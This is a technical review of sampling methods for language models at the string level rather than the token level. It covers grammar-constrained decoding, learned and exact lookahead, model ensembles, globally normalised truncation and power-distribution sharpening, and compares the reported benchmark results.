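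The score can be stable even if the chain hasn't reached its target. Because the weights of long texts can differ greatly, 500 proposals could be far too few. The chain may have just moved to the highest-weight text in each batch of 500 and stayed there.

### Learning from past samples

The methods described so far correct sampling errors after they occur. Other methods estimate the consequences of a token before choosing it. For a hard constraint, they estimate the probability that each token will lead to a valid text.

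"Grammar-Aligned Decoding" (Kanghee Park and colleagues, 2024) introduces ASAp, a method that estimates these chances from earlier samples. All the estimates start at 1, which makes sampling equivalent to masking at first. After each sample, ASAp records how much probability the mask removed at each step and lowers its estimates for the prefixes that led there.

In the 17-string example, the program needs to sample 00000 only once. It then uses the probability that the mask removed to calculate the 1/16 chance of a valid ending after a first 0, so the next text begins with 0 with the correct, lower probability.

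Most grammars have many more dead ends. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* compares ASAp to sampling without replacement, because ASAp rules out each error only after encountering it. ASAp works well when a few errors account for most of the invalid probability. When the number of possible errors grows exponentially with length, it becomes about as slow as rejection sampling.

ASAp reaches the correct distribution in the limit, but Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues note that it can take thousands of samples to start converging and that its estimates can be badly skewed on the way. On the database scripts, 100 samples from ASAp were further from the target than 100 samples from plain masking. This makes sense if ASAp has explored only some of the openings. The unexplored ones keep their optimistic estimate of 1, so ASAp favors them whether or not they are better.

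### Learned lookahead

Zhao and colleagues train a network to make the forecast, which they call a twist function, $\psi$, and then use SMC to correct its errors. For a target that multiplies a language model's probability by a score for the finished text, the ideal twist is the average score over the model's possible completions of the text so far. FUDGE is meant to learn this average when the score is a classifier's output, and Zhao and colleagues list it among the ways to train a twist.

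During generation, the program multiplies each next-token probability by the twist, rescales and draws a token. The particle's weight then changes by

$$\frac{\sum_v P(v \mid y_{<t})\;\psi(y_{<t}, v)}{\psi(y_{<t})}.$$

This compares the forecast with its own average one token later. FUDGE is exact when the two are equal. If the forecast is perfect, every weight is 1 and no correction is needed.

In the polite-reply example, a classifier that scored "Yes" at 0.8 instead of 0.6 made the program answer "Yes please" 62% of the time, although the correct share was 55%. The correction weights each first word by the average of the classifier's outputs one token later, divided by the classifier's score for that word. The weight is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 for "Yes" and 0.5/0.5 = 1 for "No". Multiplying the original shares, 0.615 and 0.385, by these weights and rescaling gives 55% and 45%. With enough particles,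 a bad forecast therefore slows sampling but doesn't distort the result.

To train the twist, Zhao and colleagues raise its value on the openings of texts drawn from the target and lower it on openings that the current twist favors. This requires texts from the target, which the method is supposed to produce. Rejection sampling can supply them if the unsteered model produces suitable texts often enough. Otherwise, Zhao and colleagues use weighted SMC samples from the partly trained twist. Each new target requires new training, so learned lookahead makes most sense when many requests share the same target. An alternative is to sample from the unsteered model and use the twist only for the weights. This can also approximate the target closely but may take many particles.

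### Automata and hidden Markov models

For some constraints and simple models, a program can compute the forecast exactly. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* uses finite automata, which read a text one token at a time and move between a fixed set of states. The program works backwards from the states that mark a valid ending to find every state that can still reach one in the number of tokens left. It forbids any token that leads to any other state.

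This solves the problem of unfinished outputs. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote function calls in JSON with a limit of 128 tokens, SMC with an ordinary mask produced valid output about 95% of the time, whether it used 4 or 16 particles, while SMC with the automaton did so 100% of the time.

The automaton shows only whether a valid ending is possible. To estimate how likely one is, the team trained a hidden Markov model to imitate the language model. Like the automaton, a hidden Markov model moves between a fixed set of states, but its moves have probabilities, so a program can sum the probabilities of all possible continuations without listing them. Combining it with the automaton gives the probability that the hidden Markov model would finish the text validly. The sampler blends this estimate with the language model's own probabilities, and SMC's weights correct for the difference between the two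 models.

The table shows percent accuracy on database queries for SMC with three samplers. The times are in milliseconds per token and come from the function-calling test, where the unconstrained model took 1.69.

| Sampler | 1 particle | 4 particles | 8 particles | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mask | 59.8 | 65.4 | 67.2 | 1.83 |
| Automaton | 59.0 | 66.8 | 69.0 | 1.86 |
| Automaton and hidden Markov model | 56.2 | 67.9 | 69.1 | 5.26 |

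With one particle, the hidden Markov model does worst because nothing corrects its errors, but with four it does best. By eight, the automaton alone is just as good and runs almost three times as fast.

A larger hidden Markov model needs fewer particles but doesn't save time. On function calls, the largest one, with 16,384 states, reached 70.5% accuracy with 4 particles, compared with 69.7% for the ordinary mask with 16. But it took 17.3 milliseconds per token, more than nine times as long as the mask, so 4 particles with this model probably take longer than 16 with the mask. Preparation was relatively quick, with about two hours on one H100 graphics processor to generate two million training samples and up to three more hours for training. Given the slower sampling, the automaton by itself seems the better choice for most users, as long as it can express their constraint.

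Finite automata can't track brackets nested to unlimited depth, and even a constraint they can express may require a very large automaton. The automaton for the database queries had 31,858 states. An attempt to build a deterministic version, in which each token leads to exactly one next state, ran out of memory.

### Reading the forecast off the parser

A program that enforces a grammar already uses a parser to track its position in the text. SHIM, which Özgü and colleagues introduced in August 2026, uses that position to predict whether the model will finish with a valid text.

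For each grammar, they had the unconstrained model write 1,000 texts and replayed them through the parser. At every token they recorded the parser's state, the progress within the current keyword or symbol, the token itself, and whether the complete text was valid. They then trained a small model, either a logistic regression or a neural network with two small hidden layers, to predict the chance of a valid text from the other three. Training takes at most five minutes. During generation, the program adds the logarithm of this predicted chance to each allowed token's logit. This is FUDGE specialised to grammars, and the mask still blocks every forbidden token.

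The next table shows each method's divergence from the target, averaged over the 14 bit-sequence grammars, and its time in seconds per text for Mistral 7B.

| Method | Average divergence | Time, bit sequences | Time, database queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | | 3.40 | 5.16 |
| Mask | 0.165 | 2.97 | 3.86 |
| ASAp, 100 samples | 0.351 | 16.62 | 80.44 |
| SHIM, neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 | 4.54 |
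| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 | 4.78 |
| SHIM, next token only | 0.129 | 2.45 | 3.95 |

SHIM removed more than three quarters of the average divergence and ran almost as fast as masking. The logistic regression was faster than the mask on bit sequences, probably because it avoided openings that force the model into long endings. The version that looks only at the next token is less dependable. On one database query its divergence was about 2.0, compared with 0.08 for the mask, because the query involved column names that differ only after many tokens.

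The comparison puts ASAp at a disadvantage because Özgü and colleagues stopped it at 100 samples, when it can need thousands. More samples would have taken too long. Even so, ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce a single text with the full grammar for database queries. In a smaller pilot, the Markov chain method took 2.4 to 20 times as long as SHIM per valid text.

SHIM's forecast never improves after training, so unlike SMC it can't get closer to the target with more computation. It was also worse than masking on one of the four database queries. SHIM learns from texts the unconstrained model wrote, and enough of them must be valid. For the database scripts of Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, 1,000 samples would contain about four valid ones. A natural remedy for the remaining error would be to use SHIM as the sampler inside SMC, with weights to correct the forecast.

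ASAp, automata and SHIM all predict whether a text will satisfy a rule. An ensemble of two language models has no rule or parser to base such a prediction on. Sampling from it depends instead on the chance that the models would keep agreeing as the text continues, so the practical choices are weighting the samples, running Markov chains or training a twist function.

### How hard exact lookahead is

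No shortcut can make the forecast exact in every case. Suppose a model reads a logical formula with 100 variables, writes 100 random bits as their values, and then writes 1 if the values satisfy the formula and 0 if they don't. Every next-token probability is easy to compute. But if the user wants only texts that end in 1, an exact forecast at the start must give the probability of that ending, which is the share of all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations that satisfy the formula. Deciding whether this share is above zero is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. Computing the share exactly means counting the solutions, which is at least as hard.

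Sampling has the same difficulty. If only one combination satisfies the formula, a program that writes the bits at random needs about 2¹⁰⁰ attempts to find it, and the weights don't help until then.

The constraint in this example is trivial, and the difficulty comes from the model. A transformer's predictions can depend on every earlier token, so two different openings generally need separate forecasts. A hidden Markov model avoids this difficulty because it summarises the past in a fixed set of states, which is why its combination with an automaton is fast to compute.

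Constraints can add another difficulty. In the automaton for the database queries, several paths can spell the same string, which makes counting distinct strings much harder than counting paths. The program counts paths, so it gives extra weight to strings with several paths and relies on SMC to correct this. For context-free grammars, which describe most programming languages, *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) cites a sampling algorithm that runs in quasi-polynomial time, slower than any fixed power of the length but much faster than exponential. However, that algorithm treats all valid strings as equally likely, whereas a language model assigns them different probabilities.

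These are worst cases, and real requests rarely contain a logical puzzle. On 14 small grammars, a logistic regression that trains in minutes predicted validity well enough to remove most of the distortion. This suggests that approximate lookahead is often easy, even though exact lookahead can be intractable.

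## Whether string-level sampling produces better text

Sampling closer to a string-level target takes extra computation, so users need to know whether it improves the text. It does so only if the sampler comes close to its target and texts from that target are better than those token-level combination already produces. Most experiments measure only the final output, so they don't test these two conditions separately. The output may be poor because the sampler missed a good target, or good only because the method drew many texts and kept one.

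### Valid queries and function calls

Hard constraints allow the cleanest test because researchers can sometimes sample from the target exactly. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Llama 3.1 8B answered 1,000 requests by calling a function. A call counted as correct only if both the function and its arguments were right. The researchers also sampled outputs from the model without constraints until one was a valid call, which gives exact samples from the string-level target.

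As the number of particles grew, SMC's accuracy approached that of exact samples from its target distribution, which were more accurate than the uncorrected output. With the largest hidden Markov model, accuracy rose from 66.5% with one particle to 71.5% with eight, and using sixteen added only 0.1 points.

The same holds for database queries, where the automaton sampler scored ten points higher with eight particles than with one. The automaton guarantees valid syntax in both cases, so the gain must come from choosing better among valid queries. SMC with an ordinary mask, which João Loula and colleagues proposed in 2025, also improved with more particles. Chan and colleagues credit Loula's team with showing earlier that closer approximations improve results when a program combines a language model with rules about syntax and meaning.

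In the experiment closest to free writing, GPT-2 Large had to write a sentence containing three to five given words. With the same number of particles, a sampler with a better forecast again produced sentences closer to the references than masking did.

### Two prompts or two models

Chan and colleagues tested ensembles on 100 questions from each of five tasks, using instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. The main experiments combined one model's scores under two prompts, weighted equally, and used SMC with ten particles to sample from the string-level combination. Accuracy is the share of the total weight on particles with correct answers, which estimates how often a single sampled answer would be right.

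Each cell below gives the percentage for the better of the two prompts, then for the string-level minimum, then for the string-level product.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 37.1 / 43.2 / 41.2 | 13.6 / 16.0 / 15.8 | 26.2 / 29.0 / 28.5 |
| Database queries | 36.9 / 42.4 / 41.9 | 54.5 / 56.4 / 56.2 | 36.4 / 35.8 / 35.7 |
| Data in JSON format | 86.1 / 89.7 / 88.9 | 95.9 / 95.6 / 95.5 | 87.8 / 88.3 / 87.1 |
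| Arithmetic word problems | 73.6 / 76.5 / 78.1 | 84.8 / 79.1 / 77.2 | 15.4 / 28.4 / 33.1 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 58.3 / 57.2 / 54.5 | 73.3 / 72.8 / 72.8 | 77.2 / 75.2 / 75.3 |

The minimum beat the better single prompt in 9 of the 15 combinations, and Llama accounts for most of the clear gains. These results are more mixed than the consistent gains that Chan and colleagues report on every task except the exam questions. Qwen lost more than five points in arithmetic, probably because its weaker prompt scored only 66.8%. Phi's accuracy in arithmetic doubled, but 15% is so low for a model of its size that the obstacle was probably the prompts or the answer format rather than the arithmetic.

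The gains came mainly from questions that both prompts sometimes answered correctly. This makes sense for methods that depend on agreement, since two prompts have little to agree on when one nearly always succeeds and the other nearly always fails. Using more than two prompts raised the minimum's accuracy further for Llama and Phi but lowered it for Qwen on word sorting and database queries.

String-level sampling has to be compared with token-level combination as well as a single prompt, because token-level combination might improve on the prompt just as much. For Phi on word sorting, the better prompt scored 26.2%. Token-level combination barely improved on this, scoring 26.6% with the minimum and 26.2% with the product, while the string-level versions scored 29.0% and 28.5%. The string-level gains are two to three points, and the confidence intervals overlap. More generally, accuracy for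 the minimum and product tended to rise over the first few particles and then stay level beyond ten. Since using a single particle is equivalent to token-level combination, this trend supports string-level sampling.

Chan and colleagues also tested whether accuracy rises as the samples get closer to the target. They measured closeness by the average of $\log\hat Z$, their estimate of the log normalising constant, and adjusted for each question's difficulty. For the minimum and product, closeness mostly had a significant positive correlation with accuracy, but for the average and maximum the correlation was weak and mostly negative. This suggests that a better sampler improves accuracy only for some targets.

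### Why an average can't beat its best member

Let $A$ be the set of correct answers to a question, and let $p_k(A)$ be the probability that model $k$ gives one of them. The string-level average with weights $w_k$ is then correct with probability

$$\Phi(A) = \sum_{y\in A}\sum_k w_k\,p_k(y) = \sum_k w_k\,p_k(A) \;\le\; \max_k p_k(A).$$

With equal weights, the averaged distribution's accuracy is exactly the mean of the models' accuracies. Better sampling can bring the measured accuracy closer to that mean but can't raise the mean. A single random sample from the averaged distribution is no more likely to be correct than one from the best model, and this also holds for accuracy averaged over many questions. But a majority vote over many samples from the averaged distribution can still do better than the best model.

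The average also provides a check on the sampler, because its accuracy should be the midpoint between the accuracies of the two prompts. In 11 of the 15 combinations, the measured accuracy was within 1.5 points of that midpoint. But Llama scored 39.3% on database queries, above the better prompt's 36.9%, which no average can exceed. Phi scored 3.9% on arithmetic, where the midpoint is 10.4%. Ten particles may have been too few for these answers, or the single prompts may have run under slightly different settings. In either case, errors of two points or more are as large as several of the gains in the table.

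In tests with two different models, Chan and colleagues found that the string-level minimum and product outperformed GaC and UniTE, the two token-level averaging methods. GaC and UniTE mostly scored below the two models' mean score. The paper calls this mean a theoretical ceiling for any equal-weight average, which is true for averages over strings but not for averages over tokens.

Suppose an answer has two steps and both must be right. One model gets the first step right 90% of the time and the second 50% of the time, and the other model does the reverse. Each model alone is right 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of the time, and so is their string-level average. Token-level averaging gets each step right 70% of the time, so the whole answer is right 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time. It can beat both models because different steps of the same answer can come from different models. GaC beat both of its models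 when Yu and colleagues combined Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B, which were equally accurate.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested GaC and UniTE on models of unequal accuracy, where earlier work had already found these methods weak. The comparison also changes several things at once, since one side multiplies the models' scores for whole strings or takes their minimum, while the other averages their scores for each token. It is good evidence against averaging a strong model with a weak one, but much weaker evidence about local normalisation.

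### Global top-k and top-p sampling

The strongest evidence against string-level sampling comes from Gareev and colleagues. They compared ordinary top-k and top-p sampling with globally normalised versions that remove the same tokens but preserve the remaining strings' relative probabilities. They tested Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using eight values of $k$ and eight of $p$. The models generated up to 512 tokens from only a start-of-document marker.

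MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1, measures how closely a set of texts resembles human writing, in this case a collection of web pages. Self-BLEU measures how much the generated texts overlap with one another, so lower values mean more variety. The figures below are for the largest model.

| Setting | MAUVE, local | MAUVE, global | Self-BLEU, local | Self-BLEU, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
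| k = 10 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.0047 | 0.1365 |
| k = 100 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.0015 | 0.0137 |
| k = 1,000 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.0008 | 0.0017 |
| k = 10,000 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| p = 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.0021 | 0.1093 |
| p = 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.0008 | 0.0080 |
| p = 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.0006 | 0.0005 |

The two methods are identical without truncation, so the difference in the first row is noise. Most of the MAUVE differences in the other rows are far larger. Across all four models and sixteen truncation settings, the global version never had the higher MAUVE score. At common settings such as $p = 0.9$, its texts also overlapped much more.

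Gareev and colleagues conclude that the distortion from local normalisation may be beneficial, and they offer three explanations. The global version produces shorter texts, because truncation removes some probability at each step and only the local version restores it. The global version also favours texts to which the model assigns very high probability, which are often dull or repetitive. Finally, once a model starts repeating itself, it assigns nearly all of its probability to tokens that truncation keeps. Local normalisation therefore barely raises the probability of these loops but does raise that of more varied text, so the loops appear less often.

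The sample texts fit these explanations. At $k = 100$, the local version of the 1.4-billion-parameter model began a report about a political gathering, while the global version began a software licence notice. Licence notices are so predictable that truncation removes very little probability at any step.

The sampler may not have reached its target, but a more accurate one probably wouldn't improve the global version's text, because it would presumably favour short, predictable texts at least as strongly.

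A more serious problem is that top-k sampling is a rule of thumb for avoiding bad tokens, so a user who sets $k = 100$ isn't asking for this target, the model's distribution over texts in which every token ranks among the top 100. The result counts against global normalisation as a general remedy, but it doesn't carry over directly to ensembles and constraints, because a user who combines two prompts or requires a valid query does want something from the finished text.

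The experiment also used no prompt, so the global version could produce any kind of document, and it often produced code or boilerplate. The reference texts were web pages, so MAUVE penalises such output even when the code is fine. A user's question would rule most of it out, but the tendency towards short and repetitive text could still persist, especially in long answers.

Gareev and colleagues found no clear improvement with model size. At $p = 0.9$, the global version's MAUVE score was 0.16 for the smallest model and 0.11 for the largest. Larger models may still behave differently, and they suggest that better calibrated ones could give better results. They used only English text and no human raters.

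### Sharpening whole answers

Low temperature also has a string-level counterpart, the power distribution, which raises the probability of each complete text to a power $\alpha$ and then rescales all the results once so that they sum to 1. *Decoupled Marginal Sharpening for Training-Free Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) motivates this by the tendency of correct answers to be more likely under the model than wrong ones, although how much this helps depends on the model and task.

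*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) illustrates the difference with two-token answers. A model begins with *a* 60% of the time and then writes another *a* 90% of the time. After *b*, both continuations are equally likely. At $\alpha = 2$, low temperature begins 31% of answers with *b*, while the power distribution begins only 21% with *b*, because each of the two answers that start with *b* has a probability of just 20% under the original model. Karan and Du argue in *Reasoning with Sampling* that the power distribution suits reasoning, where a likely token can still lead only to unlikely continuations.

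Their program writes an answer in blocks of 192 tokens. After each block, it tries ten times to revise the text so far. Each time, it picks a random position, rewrites everything after that position at low temperature, and accepts or rejects the new version by the Metropolis-Hastings rule. They tested this at $\alpha = 4$ on competition mathematics, Python programming and graduate-level science questions. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

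| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, programming | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, science | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, programming | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, mathematics | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 |
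| Phi-3.5-mini, programming | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, science | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 |

The string-level method beat low temperature in every row, by 1.5 to 14.7 points. It also beat low temperature for two of the three models on a fourth test, in which another model judged general helpfulness. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the string-level method came close to the 78.5% it reached after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. But low temperature alone achieved more than half of the string-level method's improvement over ordinary sampling in eight of the nine rows, and it adds almost no computation.

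The string-level method generated about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for answers that averaged 679 tokens. By the paper's formula, this multiplier grows in proportion to answer length, so it would be about 100 for an answer of 8,000 tokens at the same settings.

Several successors need less computation. *Power-SMC* (2026) replaces the chain of revisions with SMC and reports a speedup of 7 to 40 times. It matched or beat the original method in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) estimates the value of each continuation by sampling ahead. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the revisions at positions where the model is uncertain.

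The gains don't appear everywhere. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied the original method to Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 problems from AIME, a harder mathematics competition. On the 2025 problems, the method solved 13.8%, compared with 9.6% for standard sampling and 13.3% for taking the most likely token. On the problems from 2022 to 2024, it solved 10.0%, the same as standard sampling and slightly below the 11.1% for the most likely token. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition doubled to 13.1%. Gareev and colleagues found the same tendency to repeat in their global samples.

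### Gains from samplers that miss their target

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, find that the samplers don't get close to the power distribution. They therefore dispute that the gains in mathematics and programming show it to be a better target than low temperature.

In a test of Power-SMC with 64 particles at $\alpha = 4$, the effective sample size fell to about 8 within 64 tokens of each resampling, and by the end all the particles descended from six distinct openings. Raising $\alpha$ from 1.5 to 4 should make samples from the true target more probable, but on an example problem it hardly changed the probability of the final texts. The Metropolis-Hastings method had a similar fault. At high $\alpha$, it accepted a revision almost only when the new text was more probable, so it was searching for probable text rather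 than sampling from the target.

If the samplers are in effect searching, a plain search should do about as well. Talwar and colleagues tested a search that generates several low-temperature answers in parallel and periodically replaces the less probable ones with copies of the most probable. It does not try to sample from a particular distribution, but it largely reproduced SMC's gains.

They then tested the target more directly by fine-tuning a model to imitate it. If $p$ is the original model, $\pi_\theta$ the fine-tuned one and $\pi_\alpha$ the power distribution, training maximises

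$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\alpha\log p(y) - \log\pi_\theta(y)\big] \;=\; \log Z_\alpha - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_\alpha).$$

The first term on the left rewards texts that are likely under the original model, and the second penalizes the fine-tuned model for concentrating on a few of them. $Z_\alpha$ doesn't depend on the fine-tuned model, so raising the left-hand side must bring that model closer to the target.

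The fine-tuned model responded to changes in $\alpha$ as the target should, but its gains over low-temperature sampling were noisy and appeared only where the original model was fairly well suited to the task. Talwar and colleagues conclude that power sampling is valuable because it finds likely texts, not because it matches the power distribution.

This evidence is good but not conclusive. Because $Z_\alpha$ is unknown, the training score can show that the model is getting closer to the target, but not how far away it still is. The divergence in the formula also penalizes a model only lightly for omitting some of the target's texts altogether. The search that reproduced the gains still compares the probabilities of texts hundreds of tokens long, which low-temperature sampling never does. The finding therefore weakens the case for sampling accurately from a string distribution, but leaves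 the case for scoring longer stretches of text largely intact.

The ensemble results may have a similar explanation. SMC with ten particles gives more weight to texts on which the two prompts agree, so it could raise accuracy by selecting a good text even if the overall distribution is still wrong. To check this, one could generate ten texts with token-level combination and keep the one with the highest combined probability.

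### When a better sample makes a worse vote

The value of a target also depends on what the user does with the samples. Many systems generate several solutions to a problem and return the most common final answer. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found that replacing ordinary samples with samples from the power distribution made this method less accurate in seven of nine combinations of model and test, by up to 18.5 percentage points, even though individual samples could be correct more often.

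An example shows how both can be true. Suppose four different solutions lead to the correct answer, each with probability 0.10. One wrong solution has probability 0.15, and the remaining 0.45 is spread over 45 unrelated wrong answers.

| Final answer | Original model | Power distribution, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (four solutions) | 40% | 44% |
| Main wrong answer (one solution) | 15% | 56% |
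| All other wrong answers | 45% | under 1% |

A single sample is now right slightly more often, because the scattered wrong answers have almost disappeared. But a vote over many samples would switch from the correct answer to the wrong one. This happens because raising each solution's probability to a power favors the single most likely solution, while a vote depends on the total probability of all the solutions that reach the same answer.

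Karan and Du checked that their method preserved variety by counting a problem as solved if any of several samples was correct. The power distribution did well on this measure, but the measure depends only on the total probability of correct solutions, so it would also improve in the example.

A fixed power also affects some problems much more than others. At $\alpha = 4$, a tenfold difference in probability between two solutions becomes ten-thousandfold, so one solution can dominate when a problem's solutions vary widely in probability. Yang and colleagues therefore rank each problem's solutions by probability and limit the extra weight given to the highest-ranked ones. They apply these weights to ordinary samples, so they don't need to generate any more, and they report better results than standard voting.

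### Models and tasks still to test

The largest model in the constraint, ensemble and truncation experiments is Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters. Karan and Du, and Talwar and colleagues, sharpened models with about 7 billion or fewer. Chan and colleagues note that their findings may not transfer to larger models or to those trained for reasoning. Such models write much longer answers, which lets the step constants vary more and makes accurate sampling harder. They may also agree with each other more often or follow formats more reliably, which would leave less to correct.

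The positive results for constraints and ensembles come from tasks with short answers or fixed formats, and nearly all of these tasks have a definite right answer. Chan and colleagues didn't test stories, dialogue or other open-ended writing. Gareev and colleagues did, but with small base models and a target that few users would ask for. A useful next test would be to give an instruction-tuned model two prompts for style or content and have people compare token-level and string-level versions of the same piece.

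These comparisons also don't test steering away from unwanted text, because none of them involves subtracting a model's scores. They therefore don't show whether DExperts, PREADD or proxy-tuning would produce better text at the string level, even where a string-level distribution exists.

Few of the comparisons give token-level combination as much computation as string-level sampling. A user with enough computing power to run ten particles could instead generate ten token-level texts and take a vote on the answer. When Huang and colleagues combined four models on arithmetic problems, such a vote did better than combining next-token scores.
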